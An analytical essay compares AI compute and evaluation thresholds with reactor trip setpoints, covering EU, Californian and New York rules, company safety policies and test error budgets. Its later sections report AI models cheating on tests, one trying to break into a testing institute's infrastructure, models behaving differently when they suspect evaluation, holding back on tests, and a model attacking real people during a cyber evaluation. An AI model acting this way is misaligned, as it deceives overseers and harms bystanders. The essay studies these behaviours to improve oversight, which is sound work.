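California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. It applies to anyone who has trained such a model or started to, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material change, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier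 Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Developers above the threshold must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, update it every year and send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk.

New York's governor signed the state's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. As a bill, it covered only large developers of frontier models and included a threshold in dollars, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. It is harder for developers to get around a dollar threshold than a compute threshold by changing the kind of work they do. Casper and colleagues note that machine-written training data takes a lot of compute but little money, while human-written data takes little compute but a lot of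 money, so they recommend separate thresholds for compute and money.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 was the first rule with a compute threshold. It required developers to report to the US government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if they were trained mainly on biological sequence data. Pistillo and Villalobos found that no known model had crossed the 10²⁶ threshold by the end of 2024. President Trump revoked the order on taking office.

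In industrial protection terms, the compute thresholds in these laws are all screening thresholds. None of the laws makes a model stop when it crosses one. EU officials can now take a model off the market, but they would do so because of what they had found out about it, not because of its training compute.

### From operations to harm

A reactor's flux trip is based on a validated link between power and fuel damage. The equivalent argument for compute has three links, each weaker than the one before.

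The first link, from compute to prediction error, is strong. A model's error on unseen text falls smoothly as compute, data and parameters grow together, a pattern researchers call "scaling laws". The second link is from prediction error to useful abilities, which can improve suddenly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Small versions could hardly do arithmetic, and performance rose well above chance only at about 2 × 10²² training operations. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct sum. They may be right, but many dangerous abilities are also all-or-nothing, since a break-in that nearly works does little damage.

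The last link, between a model's abilities and the harm it causes, depends on who uses the model, how widely, and with what safeguards. Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, call compute a crude proxy for capabilities and an even cruder one for risk.

Sara Hooker, who headed the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the case against compute thresholds in a 2024 essay. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises it. Better data, new designs and improvements after pre-training all raise ability without a matching rise in compute, and small models often beat big ones. One of its examples is Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, which outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. (Cohere sells AI models itself and has an interest in how regulators draw the line.)

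The example is less damaging than it looks, because the laws count operations. Falcon's developers trained it on about 3.5 trillion tokens, and Llama's used about 15 trillion. By the formula above, Falcon took 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations and Llama 7.2 × 10²³. Llama, the better model, has 22 times fewer parameters but used only about five times less compute. That is still a serious error for a measuring instrument, and compute still ranks the weaker model higher.

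Part of that factor comes from progress in algorithms. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, better algorithms have had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. If that rate has held, an ability that took 10²⁵ operations in December 2023, when EU negotiators agreed on the Act, takes about 6 × 10²³ three years later. The threshold would now be 16 times too high for the ability it originally marked, which instrument engineers would treat as drift in a constant direction.

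### Substitutes for training compute

A developer can also make up for training compute deliberately. Pistillo and Villalobos collected estimates of how much several techniques save:

| Technique | Training compute saved at equal ability | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| More computing per request, most tasks | About 100-fold | 100 to 1,000 times the usual computing per request, after which gains level off |
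| More computing per request, mathematics and coding | 1,000- to 10,000-fold | 100,000 to a million times the usual computing |
| Learning from an existing model | Up to about 10-fold | A suitable teacher must exist |
| Enlarging a trained model | 20 to 76 percent | A smaller trained model must exist |

Inference is the computing a model does when it is used. A model can do more of it by reasoning at greater length, or by producing many answers and keeping the best. The "usual" amount in the table is what a model needs if its developer balanced its size and training data to get the most from the training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, that is about 10¹¹ operations per request. If a user raises this a thousandfold, to 10¹⁴, the model should perform roughly like one trained with 10²⁶ operations, which is ten times the EU line, even though its own training compute is a tenth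 of that line.

Pistillo and Villalobos doubt that companies will often do this to avoid regulation, because it makes every request more expensive. That is reasonable for a product with millions of users, but less reassuring when someone wants a single dangerous answer. An A100 at full speed performs 10¹⁴ operations in a third of a second, so even if every token required that many, a thousand-token answer would take between five and six minutes.

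The estimates are rough because they come from experiments designed for other purposes, and the exchange rate varies from task to task. The much larger savings in mathematics and coding presumably depend on being able to check answers automatically, which isn't possible for many dangerous tasks. But since 2024, developers have moved a good deal of their computing from training to inference, which the EU's cumulative count excludes.

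The third row of the table is mostly distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, called its teacher. The amount of compute saved varies a lot between experiments. In one, distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less compute. In another, a model called MiniMA used one-fiftieth as much compute as its teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos describe how a developer could train a large model in secret, never sell it, and use it to teach a smaller one that stays below the threshold. They suggest applying the full rules to any model whose teacher was above the threshold, or lowering the threshold tenfold for distilled models. Either way, an inspector would have to know where a model's training data came from, which can't be determined from the operations count alone.

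Some harms need very little compute. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, examined the scores of more than 5,000 openly available language models on six standard tests and found that the model size needed for an average score of 35 percent had fallen about tenfold in a year. He also estimated how much compute it would take to run disinformation networks, voice-cloning fraud, sexual extortion and similar campaigns at the scale of historical cases, using models with under 30 billion parameters. Ten older Nvidia chips, which together cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would exceed his upper estimates for all of them.

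Puri acknowledges that developers may have tuned models to the tests, and that nobody has fully shown models of this size to be good enough for every campaign he simulated. He also measures size and running costs, which aren't the same as training compute. Still, a model with 30 billion parameters would need 56 trillion training tokens to reach the EU line, so almost all models of this kind are below it. A line low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop common legitimate workloads, such as predicting protein structures and training recommendation engines, because Puri found that these needed more computing than any of the campaigns.

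The laws were written with somewhat different dangers in mind. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that the thresholds are meant to catch new abilities, such as real help with a biological weapon, which should appear first in the largest models. Puri's results don't contradict this, but they suggest that an ability caught when it first appears will be available in models below the threshold a few years later.

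### How many models cross the lines

Progress in algorithms makes a fixed compute threshold too high for the abilities it was meant to mark, while growth in training runs pushes more models over it. At the end of 2024, about 20 models appeared to be above 10²⁵ FLOP and none above 10²⁶. By April 2025, the figures were about 30 and 2, according to Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). Their median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10²⁵ and 81 above 10²⁶, and they expect the yearly increase to grow each year.

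The evidence so far is consistent with the forecast's direction but isn't enough to test its size. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models were expected to pass the EU line in the coming months. All such counts are estimates, because many developers don't publish their training compute.

Kumar and Manning warn that these numbers could strain regulators. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). With the same staff, the 2028 forecast would mean between four and five models per employee.

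Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany had already pushed for a higher threshold in 2025 to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, supported revising the threshold and letting developers rebut the presumption of risk. The Commission can change it without a new law, but as of April 2026 had not committed to doing so. Technicians know which way to correct a drifting pressure gauge, but it isn't obvious which way to move the compute threshold. Heim and Koessler note that better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while a growing number of models that turn out to be harmless is a reason to raise it.

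### Filter or trigger

Much of the disagreement over compute thresholds narrows once their purpose is clear. Heim and Koessler want to use them as a first filter. Models above the threshold would get attention from regulators and undergo tests, and the results would determine which safeguards they need. Some precautions could also start at the threshold, if the developer can drop them when they prove unnecessary. Heim and Koessler say Hooker's essay misses this distinction between selecting models for scrutiny and deciding their safeguards, and that it misdescribes existing laws. Cohere's own recommendations include complementary measures, thresholds that change over time and a clearer method of counting compute, and Heim and Koessler could accept most of these.

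People still disagree about whether a filter this coarse is worth having. Transformer argues that somebody has to decide which models to test. Without a threshold, every developer would have to pay for expensive tests of dangerous abilities, which would hurt start-ups most. Most alternatives either can't be measured until later, like the number of users, or track ability less well. This argument is persuasive as long as the most dangerous models are also the ones trained with the most compute. If heavy inference and distillation break that connection, the filter will spare start-ups but miss the dangerous models.

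*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) concludes that compute thresholds should not be used alone and work best as an easy initial screen. It compares possible metrics by how early and how easily they can be determined, and whether outsiders can check them. Compute is available earliest, test results only once the model exists, and effects on society only after release. The report recommends choosing a metric to fit the purpose of a rule, such as test results to prevent misuse of a particular ability, or the number of users to address wide disruption. It also recommends that regulators be able to change the threshold's value or replace the metric entirely.

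In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" with training compute as the trigger. It would prevent any training run above a set total, using licences, chip registries and limits built into the chips. They acknowledge that compute is an indirect proxy, but they use it because tests of dangerous abilities can only find the dangers that someone thought to test for, whereas a cap on compute also holds back abilities nobody has imagined. This is an advantage because, although a reactor's designers can list the ways fuel overheats, nobody has a similar list for a model more capable than any before it.

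The difficulty is deciding where to set the cap. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel revise it using tests of broad ability, lowering it when a model reaches a given score with less compute than before. They also call for a substantial safety margin but do not calculate one.

The industrial method can be used to estimate the margin. Suppose, for illustration, that models become dangerous at the level of ability that 10²⁷ operations of training produce today. More inference can reduce the training compute needed for that ability by a factor of 100, and distillation can reduce it by a factor of 10. A year of progress in algorithms, until the panel next meets, reduces it by a factor of 2.5. These errors all act in the same direction and a developer can choose to combine them, so they count in full, as biases do. Together they come to a factor of 2,500, which puts the cap at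 4 × 10²³ operations. The techniques may overlap in practice, which would make the total factor smaller. Llama-3 8B, which runs on a good laptop, would have been over this cap. Pistillo and Villalobos counted hundreds of models above 10²³ operations at the end of 2024.

A cap that low would stop much of ordinary AI development, and a higher one would rely on developers not combining the substitutes. Supporters of a pause may accept the lower cap because they consider the danger great enough. But they would be choosing the number as a matter of policy, as one chooses a speed limit, because no safety analysis has produced an analytical limit from which to calculate it.

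### Compute against the five requirements

The first requirement is a variable that someone can read during operation, and training compute meets it only during training. Afterwards the total is fixed, so a model that answers homework questions in the morning and hacks a bank in the afternoon has the same training compute at both times. A setpoint on training compute therefore cannot trip a running system. Further fine-tuning would raise the total, but usually by very little, even when it removes a model's refusals.

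The link to harm is the weakest part of the case for a compute setpoint. There is good evidence that more training compute produces more capable models on average, but nobody has shown that a particular danger begins at a particular amount of compute.

A developer who counts training compute honestly under an agreed rule should be able to get the total right to within some tens of percent, but substitution can shift the ability behind that total by a factor of 100 or more. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that regulators rely on figures developers report themselves, and that neither the EU nor the US had set up an independent technical means of checking them. Cloud companies' billing records would help, though they don't cover a developer's own machines or a run split between several providers. Software that recognises AI training from power use and network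 traffic has been 95 percent accurate, but researchers haven't systematically tested it against anyone trying to hide training.

Compute does far better at leaving time to act. In the 93-day run described earlier, the last 1 percent of the operations takes 22 hours, and anyone who knows the training plan and the elapsed time can predict weeks ahead when the run will cross the setpoint. Few industrial trips use a variable that changes so slowly and predictably.

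Shutting down a finished model doesn't remove the hazard, because the weights remain. Halting a training run at its compute cap also leaves a partly trained model, which the developer can keep, copy or train further elsewhere. But if the cap is below the dangerous level, the model won't have the dangerous ability when the run stops.

So compute could serve as the trip variable for a training run, with the permitted total as the setpoint. The final element could be in the chips. Ansari describes designs in which each chip holds an allowance of operations, counts down as it works and stops at zero until it receives a new licence. Nvidia's H100 chips already have operation counters, but Nvidia designed these for debugging and firmware can access them, so a determined developer might tamper with them. By an estimate Ansari cites, leading chip firms would take 18 months to four years to develop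 a version fit for enforcement, which would then take another four years to become common enough to matter.

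## Evaluation results as setpoints

A cap on training compute limits a model's abilities without measuring them. An evaluation measures the hazard more directly, because testers can compare a model's score on dangerous tasks with a level they chose in advance. Several AI companies base their safety policies on this comparison, and the EU asks for it in the code that accompanies its AI Act.

### From a score to a safeguard

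A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or a rule requires stronger safeguards or a halt. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared twelve company policies in 2025. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that nine had such thresholds and eight had conditions for halting development.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, shows how an evaluation score can lead to action. In one test, the model had to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, and it completed every step in 2 of 10 attempts. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model reaches the "High" level of cyber ability if it removes the bottlenecks that limit cyberattacks, for instance by automating complete attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards, started a programme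 of trusted access and published the results. The threshold contains no number, so someone had to decide whether 2 out of 10 on a simulated network met this description.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 instead defines its cyber threshold by consequences. A model reaches the threshold if it gives attackers enough extra help to add expected harm on a severe scale. A model can therefore meet OpenAI's threshold but not DeepMind's.

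Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has four thresholds, which concern known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned systems with access to sensitive assets, and AI that automates research. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed them. It decides this for each model in a system card, the report published with a release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as able to help people make known weapons but not new ones. The model had not improved on several weaknesses that kept an earlier model below the higher threshold, so Anthropic kept the biological safeguards it was already using.

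Anthropic's table of thresholds has no row for cyberattacks. In April 2026 its Claude Mythos Preview completed the simulated network attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 for GPT-5.5. Only OpenAI's policy required a response. Anthropic can still apply safeguards without a threshold. Its *System Card* (2026) for the later Mythos 5.1 describes direct access for vetted users only, a restriction the company chose without a policy tying it to an evaluation score.

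Most of these thresholds work more like interlocks than trips. An interlock in a plant blocks a step, such as starting a pump, until a condition is met. Similarly, a developer may release a model that has crossed a threshold once the safeguards are in place, and halting is the fallback if they aren't.

### What Anthropic's third version dropped

Anthropic's earlier policies had something closer to a trip condition. They set out levels of ability with safeguards for each, and committed the company to pausing development and release if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, lists what the company removed in the third version, published on 24 February 2026: the pause commitment, the safeguards for levels beyond the next one, the category of radiological and nuclear risks, and the references to cyber operations.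 Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added regular risk reports.

Anthropic's main justification is that a company that stops alone falls behind less careful competitors. Its other justification, which matters more for setpoints, is that the company had an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, because crossing one would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund add that a footnote in the old policy contained an escape clause in case competitors weren't taking similar measures, so the commitment had never been unconditional.

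The July version keeps one condition for delay. If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one too, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In form, this is a trip condition with two inputs that must both be true. The first is a judgement about the model's ability, and the second concerns rival companies' unreleased models. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell whether the condition holds.

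At the end of November 2026, Anthropic delayed its newest model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a delay in training, while *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a delay in release to strengthen safeguards against hacking. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". The delay resembles the manual trip at Beaver Valley, which depends on an operator rather than a setpoint. It also concerned hacking, for which the July policy has no threshold.

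### Thresholds for ability and thresholds for risk

A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm instead of the ability that might cause it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from other industries. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. For AI, a threshold might be that the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points.

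Risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds because they concern the harm itself, but estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. A company under a strict risk threshold would also have an incentive to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

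Reactor engineers work in much the same order. Their safety limit corresponds to the risk threshold, their analytical limit to the capability threshold, and their setpoint to the test score at which the developer acts. Deriving a capability threshold from a risk threshold requires a model of how capability leads to harm, and deriving a score from the capability threshold requires an error calculation. Most current company policies contain neither the model nor the calculation.

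### The margin in the EU's code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security uses the terms "trigger points" and "safety margins", which sound like they describe a trip system.

Trigger points prompt lighter tests between full risk assessments but do not themselves stop anything. Developers define them by criteria such as elapsed time, training compute, stage of development, or a change in who can use the model and with which tools.

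The stopping condition depends on risk tiers. For each risk, the developer defines measurable tiers based on the model's abilities, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. It must also leave a safety margin that allows for growth in ability after the test, incomplete elicitation, the accuracy of similar past assessments, and users who get around the safeguards. If the risk is not acceptable with the margin included, the developer must not simply proceed, and may have to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

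This list matches the headings of an instrument engineer's error budget. But the Code contains no formula for the margin and requires no confidence level comparable to the 95/95 criterion, so each developer decides how large its margin should be.

### An error budget for a test score

Suppose a capability threshold corresponds to passing 60 percent of all tasks of some kind, and a model passes 20 of the 50 tasks in a test, or 40 percent. If the 50 tasks are an independent random sample, the usual 95 percent interval runs from 28 to 54 percent, so the model appears to be below the threshold.

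However, the testers may not have brought out the model's full ability. Suppose they allow an illustrative 10 points for what better prompts, tools or extra training might add. Like a bias in a reactor's instruments, this error is added in full, which raises the upper bound from 54 to 64 percent. The developer can then no longer rule out that the model has crossed the threshold.

For the total to stay within 60 percent, the upper bound before the allowance must be no higher than 50 percent. The highest score that meets this condition is 18 passes out of 50, so a developer who wants to protect a threshold of 60 percent must act at a setpoint of 19 passes, or 38 percent. With 500 tasks, the interval for the same score of 40 percent would shrink to between 36 and 44 percent, and the model would be below the threshold even with the allowance. But more tasks reduce only the sampling error, and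 the 10-point allowance would remain.

Even the sampling error is easy to underestimate, because test designers often write several versions of one task. If the 50 tasks are ten tasks in five versions each, and the model always passes or fails all five together, the score is effectively 4 out of 10 and the interval runs from 17 to 69 percent.

Some real tests are no larger than that. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anterola and colleagues give an exact interval of about 3 to 56 percent for its success rate. Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10, but if the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would turn up about one time in six.

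Anthropic also ran trials of how much its models help people write laboratory protocols, and set a threshold of 2 for the improvement ratio. Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 and Opus 4.5 scored 1.97. Testers judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anthropic reported these ratios without confidence intervals, so readers can't tell whether the true ratios are above or below 2.

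Elicitation is a larger problem, because a test with a fixed token budget measures the model's ability only at that budget, and an attacker may use more tokens. On the simulated network, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens per attempt improved performance by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off.

Leaked test items cause an error in the opposite direction. If a model passes 20 of 50 tasks, but 10 of those passes are from memory because the tasks were in its training data, it scores 40 percent overall but only 25 percent on the other 40 tasks. This error is on the safe side for a trip, though it can cause spurious trips. Testers can estimate it by testing the model on new tasks that they have kept secret.

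Undetected cheating also inflates scores. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) treats the cheating it detects as a lower bound because its monitor may miss some cases. In one AISI test that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing infrastructure.

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can't show further progress. Leading models score about 93 percent on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. The water gauge at Three Mile Island had the same problem once the level rose above the top of its scale. Measuring further progress requires a harder test.

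The last error is the difference between a test and real use. For instance, the simulated network gives every model the same way in, while a real attacker has to find one. North Sea gas detectors did far worse in service than in experiments, and the industry learned this only because operators had reported leaks for more than 20 years. AI developers have no comparable record yet. Anterola and colleagues hope that the incident reports required by the EU and California will start one.

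| Source of error | Effect on the measured ability | Known bound? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Too high or too low | Yes, if the tasks are independent |
| Incomplete elicitation | Too low | No: scores still rise with a larger budget |
| Leaked tasks | Too high | Partly: new, secret tasks expose it |
| Undetected cheating | Too high | No: detected cases give only a minimum |
| Saturation | Hides differences near the top | No: testers need a harder test |
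| Difference from real use | Too high or too low | No, without records from real use |
| A model that recognises the test | Too low if the model holds back | No |

An engineer trying to apply the reactor formula would have a figure for the sampling error and almost nothing to enter for the biases.

### Expected harm and a floor for cyber ability

Anterola and colleagues propose minimum thresholds that all companies could share. For the misuse of AI by criminals, they start from the expected harm of each type of attack in a year:

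expected harm = *N* × *P* × *h*,

where *N* is the number of attempts, *P* the chance that an attempt succeeds and *h* the harm from a success. They calculate this with and without AI and add up the differences over all types of attack. The result is multiplied by an exposure factor, which is 1 if the public can use the model through the developer's servers. It is lower if only vetted customers can, and may be above 1 if anyone can download the weights and remove the safeguards.

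Suppose there are 1,000 attempts a year and each success causes $1 million of harm. If AI raises the chance of success from 2 to 5 percent, expected annual harm rises from $20 million to $50 million. The added harm is $30 million with public access, or $3 million if vetting reduces the exposure factor to 0.1.

The estimate for cybercrime as a whole starts from worldwide damage of about $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add an estimated $67.9 billion. Laws in California and New York treat damage above $1 billion as catastrophic. To keep the added harm below that figure, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of what public access allows.

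These figures show how the calculation works, but they are not ready for use as limits. Most of the inputs are the researchers' own assumptions. About 73 percent of the added harm comes from phishing and other low-skill crime, where defenders also use AI, but the calculation does not account for better defence. It also compares a yearly total with a legal limit for single incidents. Anterola and colleagues defend only the conclusion that the added harm from public access exceeds $1 billion for every baseline in their range. Even the lowest baseline would give about $14 billion.

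Under the proposed floor, a model would need stronger safeguards as soon as it completes the whole simulated network attack in at least one attempt, with a budget of 100 million tokens and with the software and number of attempts fixed in advance. This floor doesn't depend on the dollar figures. No model had met it before 2026, and it would have required both OpenAI and Anthropic to act in April 2026. Planned higher levels cover finding vulnerabilities autonomously and breaking into well-defended targets.

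This is about as close as a capability threshold has come to an industrial trip condition, since two people with the same test records would agree on whether a model had met it. But ten attempts are too few to reliably detect a low success rate. The rule applies when the lower end of the confidence interval is above zero, and one success is enough when the interval is calculated with the exact method. A model that completes the attack 5 percent of the time would fail all ten attempts 60 percent of the time. Ten failures are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a success rate as high as 26 percent.

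To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 5 percent, testers would need 59 failures in a row, the same number that instrument engineers need when they assume no particular error curve. That would take up to 5.9 billion tokens. At the prices in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), that many tokens would cost between $47,000 and $236,000, depending on how many the model reads and how many it writes, and a company that trains such models can afford that.

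### Why biology has no number

Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological weapons and found too little evidence to set a threshold. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to escaping detection, and multiply the chances of success at each stage. If people already succeed at one stage 80 percent of the time, perfect advice on that stage can raise the overall chance by at most a quarter. AI models help most with the stages that depend on information, while the need for physical work and hands-on skill limits the overall chance. AI design tools and laboratory automation are now weakening those barriers too.

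In cybercrime, breach records can correct a wrong estimate, and in reactor design, tests on heated rods can correct a wrong formula for when steam will blanket the fuel. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that there are effectively no attempts to count, nobody has observed how often the full chain of steps in an attack succeeds, and the harm is hypothetical. Experts can estimate each stage, but they have no outcomes to check their estimates against. There is also no test that covers the full chain, has been validated by several organisations and still leaves room for higher scores.

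So they only describe what a future threshold would need. It would apply when simulations based on expert estimates show that AI raises the chance of success by more than a set factor, such as 2, and the increase comes from the difficult stages. For now, companies apply their biological thresholds by judgement.

### The speed of AI research

Anterola and colleagues propose a speed threshold for AI that automates AI research. A model crosses it if it causes AI to progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months.

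A threshold of 12 months of extra progress can be derived from the companies' own policies. OpenAI's threshold is progress at five times the 2024 rate, kept up for several months. If that means three months, the result is 15 months of progress, a gain of 12. Anthropic's threshold is twice the normal rate, or two years of progress in one, which is also a gain of 12 months.

The index used to measure progress combines many benchmarks. Mythos Preview scored 161, which was 16 points more than a Claude model released 134 days earlier. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, or 2.7 times the baseline of 16.4. This was below the threshold of five times the baseline, but it would have exceeded a setpoint of 2. The factor of five is based on what three companies had already accepted, because nobody can yet calculate how much harm a given speed of progress would cause. The method also measures only past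 progress, and Mythos Preview could speed up research only after it existed.

Anthropic has since used a forecast. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company stated in an amended prospectus of 10 November that it had met its research threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to have, rather than on observations of current ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, the company stated that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true. A forecast leaves more time to act, but outsiders can't check it against a measurement. Reactor trips also rely on prediction, for example by responding to how fast the coolant is warming, but they use a formula that engineers have tested.

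### Claude Mythos 5.2

Mythos 5.2 is a hard case for any setpoint based on behavioural tests. Suppose testers put it in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to limit what a program can reach, and it uses files from outside the sandbox in 3 percent of scenarios. The model would pass if the limit were 5 percent.

But a low score means less if the model suspects it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96 percent of the runs in one test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

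A model can suspect it is being tested and still behave as it would anywhere else, so what matters is how much the suspicion changes its behaviour. Using tools for reading internal states, Anthropic linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives hardly any estimate of how this awareness changed those choices.

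*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on whether models cheat less when told that their environment measures behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, cheated in 34 percent of runs on a task designed to tempt it. When the instructions began with a sentence stating that the environment measured agents' behaviour, it cheated in only 7 percent. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the same sentence reduced cheating only from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

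The bias could be large. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96 percent of runs and misbehaves only in some of the other 4 percent. A measured rate of 3 percent, as in the supposed sandbox test, would then mean that it misbehaves in 75 percent of the runs where it suspects nothing. Only the 96 percent is a reported figure, so this is a limiting case, not an estimate. If suspicion had the same proportional effect as peralice's sentence, the rate without suspicion would be about 15 percent. The model may also just behave well, in which case 3 percent would be about right. The sandbox result alone couldn't show which of these is true.

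Even the direction of the bias is uncertain. During an AISI cyber evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) repeated the situation in simulations and found that the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. A model that believes it is in a test may therefore behave worse. Mythos 5 also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

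Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model suspected it was being tested. A bad result can therefore justify a trip, but a good result is weak grounds for clearing a model that recognises tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

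### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical relationships tend to break down once a government uses them for control. The general version, known as Goodhart's law, is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops tracking what it measured.

AI developers choose between versions of a model partly by their test scores, whereas reactors are not selected for their flux detector readings. Suppose a developer has ten versions that would each pass 40 percent of all dangerous tasks, tests each on 50 tasks and releases the one with the lowest score. Even if nobody cheats, that score will average about 29 percent by chance alone, which is 11 points too low. Training on the results is a stronger form of selection, because a model can improve its score by learning to recognise tests instead of by becoming safer. The late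 version of o3 gives reason to worry about this, because it kept or broke its promise depending on what it had learned about the grader.

A company can also move the threshold. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that many models already gave "significant help" towards new chemical and biological weapons if its policy was read literally. It thought this reading matched the risk poorly and expected to change the wording. Under the July version, a model crosses the threshold only if it can replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists. The new wording is clearer and lowers the level of harm that counts, but it requires much more ability and came after models had met the old wording. A reactor operator can raise a setpoint too, but only with a new analysis of what the plant can withstand.

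Anthropic also tightened the test for its research threshold. Progress must now be twice as fast as the fastest extended progress on record, as well as twice the expected rate. The company still declared this threshold met in November, which counts against the suspicion that it changes its thresholds only to avoid crossing them. Since the third version, however, such a declaration has not triggered an automatic pause. Anthropic may therefore have less reason to avoid making one, and its assessments may be more honest as a result.

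### Early warnings, outside testers and the burden of proof

One response to uncertain tests is to act earlier. DeepMind, for example, sets alert thresholds below its critical levels. On the simulated network, an alert based on the number of steps completed would have given early warning of complete attacks. Claude models averaged 11 steps in November 2025, 16 in February 2026 and 22 in April, but completed no attacks until April, when they completed 6 out of 10. The warning would have been rough, since GPT-5.5 also averaged 22 steps but completed only 2 attacks.

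The alert has to be set low enough to allow for growth between tests. From February to April the average rose by 6 steps in 61 days, or about 9 steps in three months. A developer who tested every three months and wanted warning before 22 steps would have needed an alert at 13. That works if progress doesn't speed up and the next model doesn't deliberately underperform, which would lower its score on the warning test too.

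Outside testers have less reason than the developer to want a low score. METR tested Mythos 5.1's ability to automate research, and its findings agreed with Anthropic's. But outside testing is largely voluntary. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). AISI did test a version of Mythos 5.2 before release. A nuclear regulator wouldn't accept a protection system that the operator could leave disconnected for one run. Outside testers also face the problem of models that recognise tests; the 96 percent figure comes from AISI's own testing.

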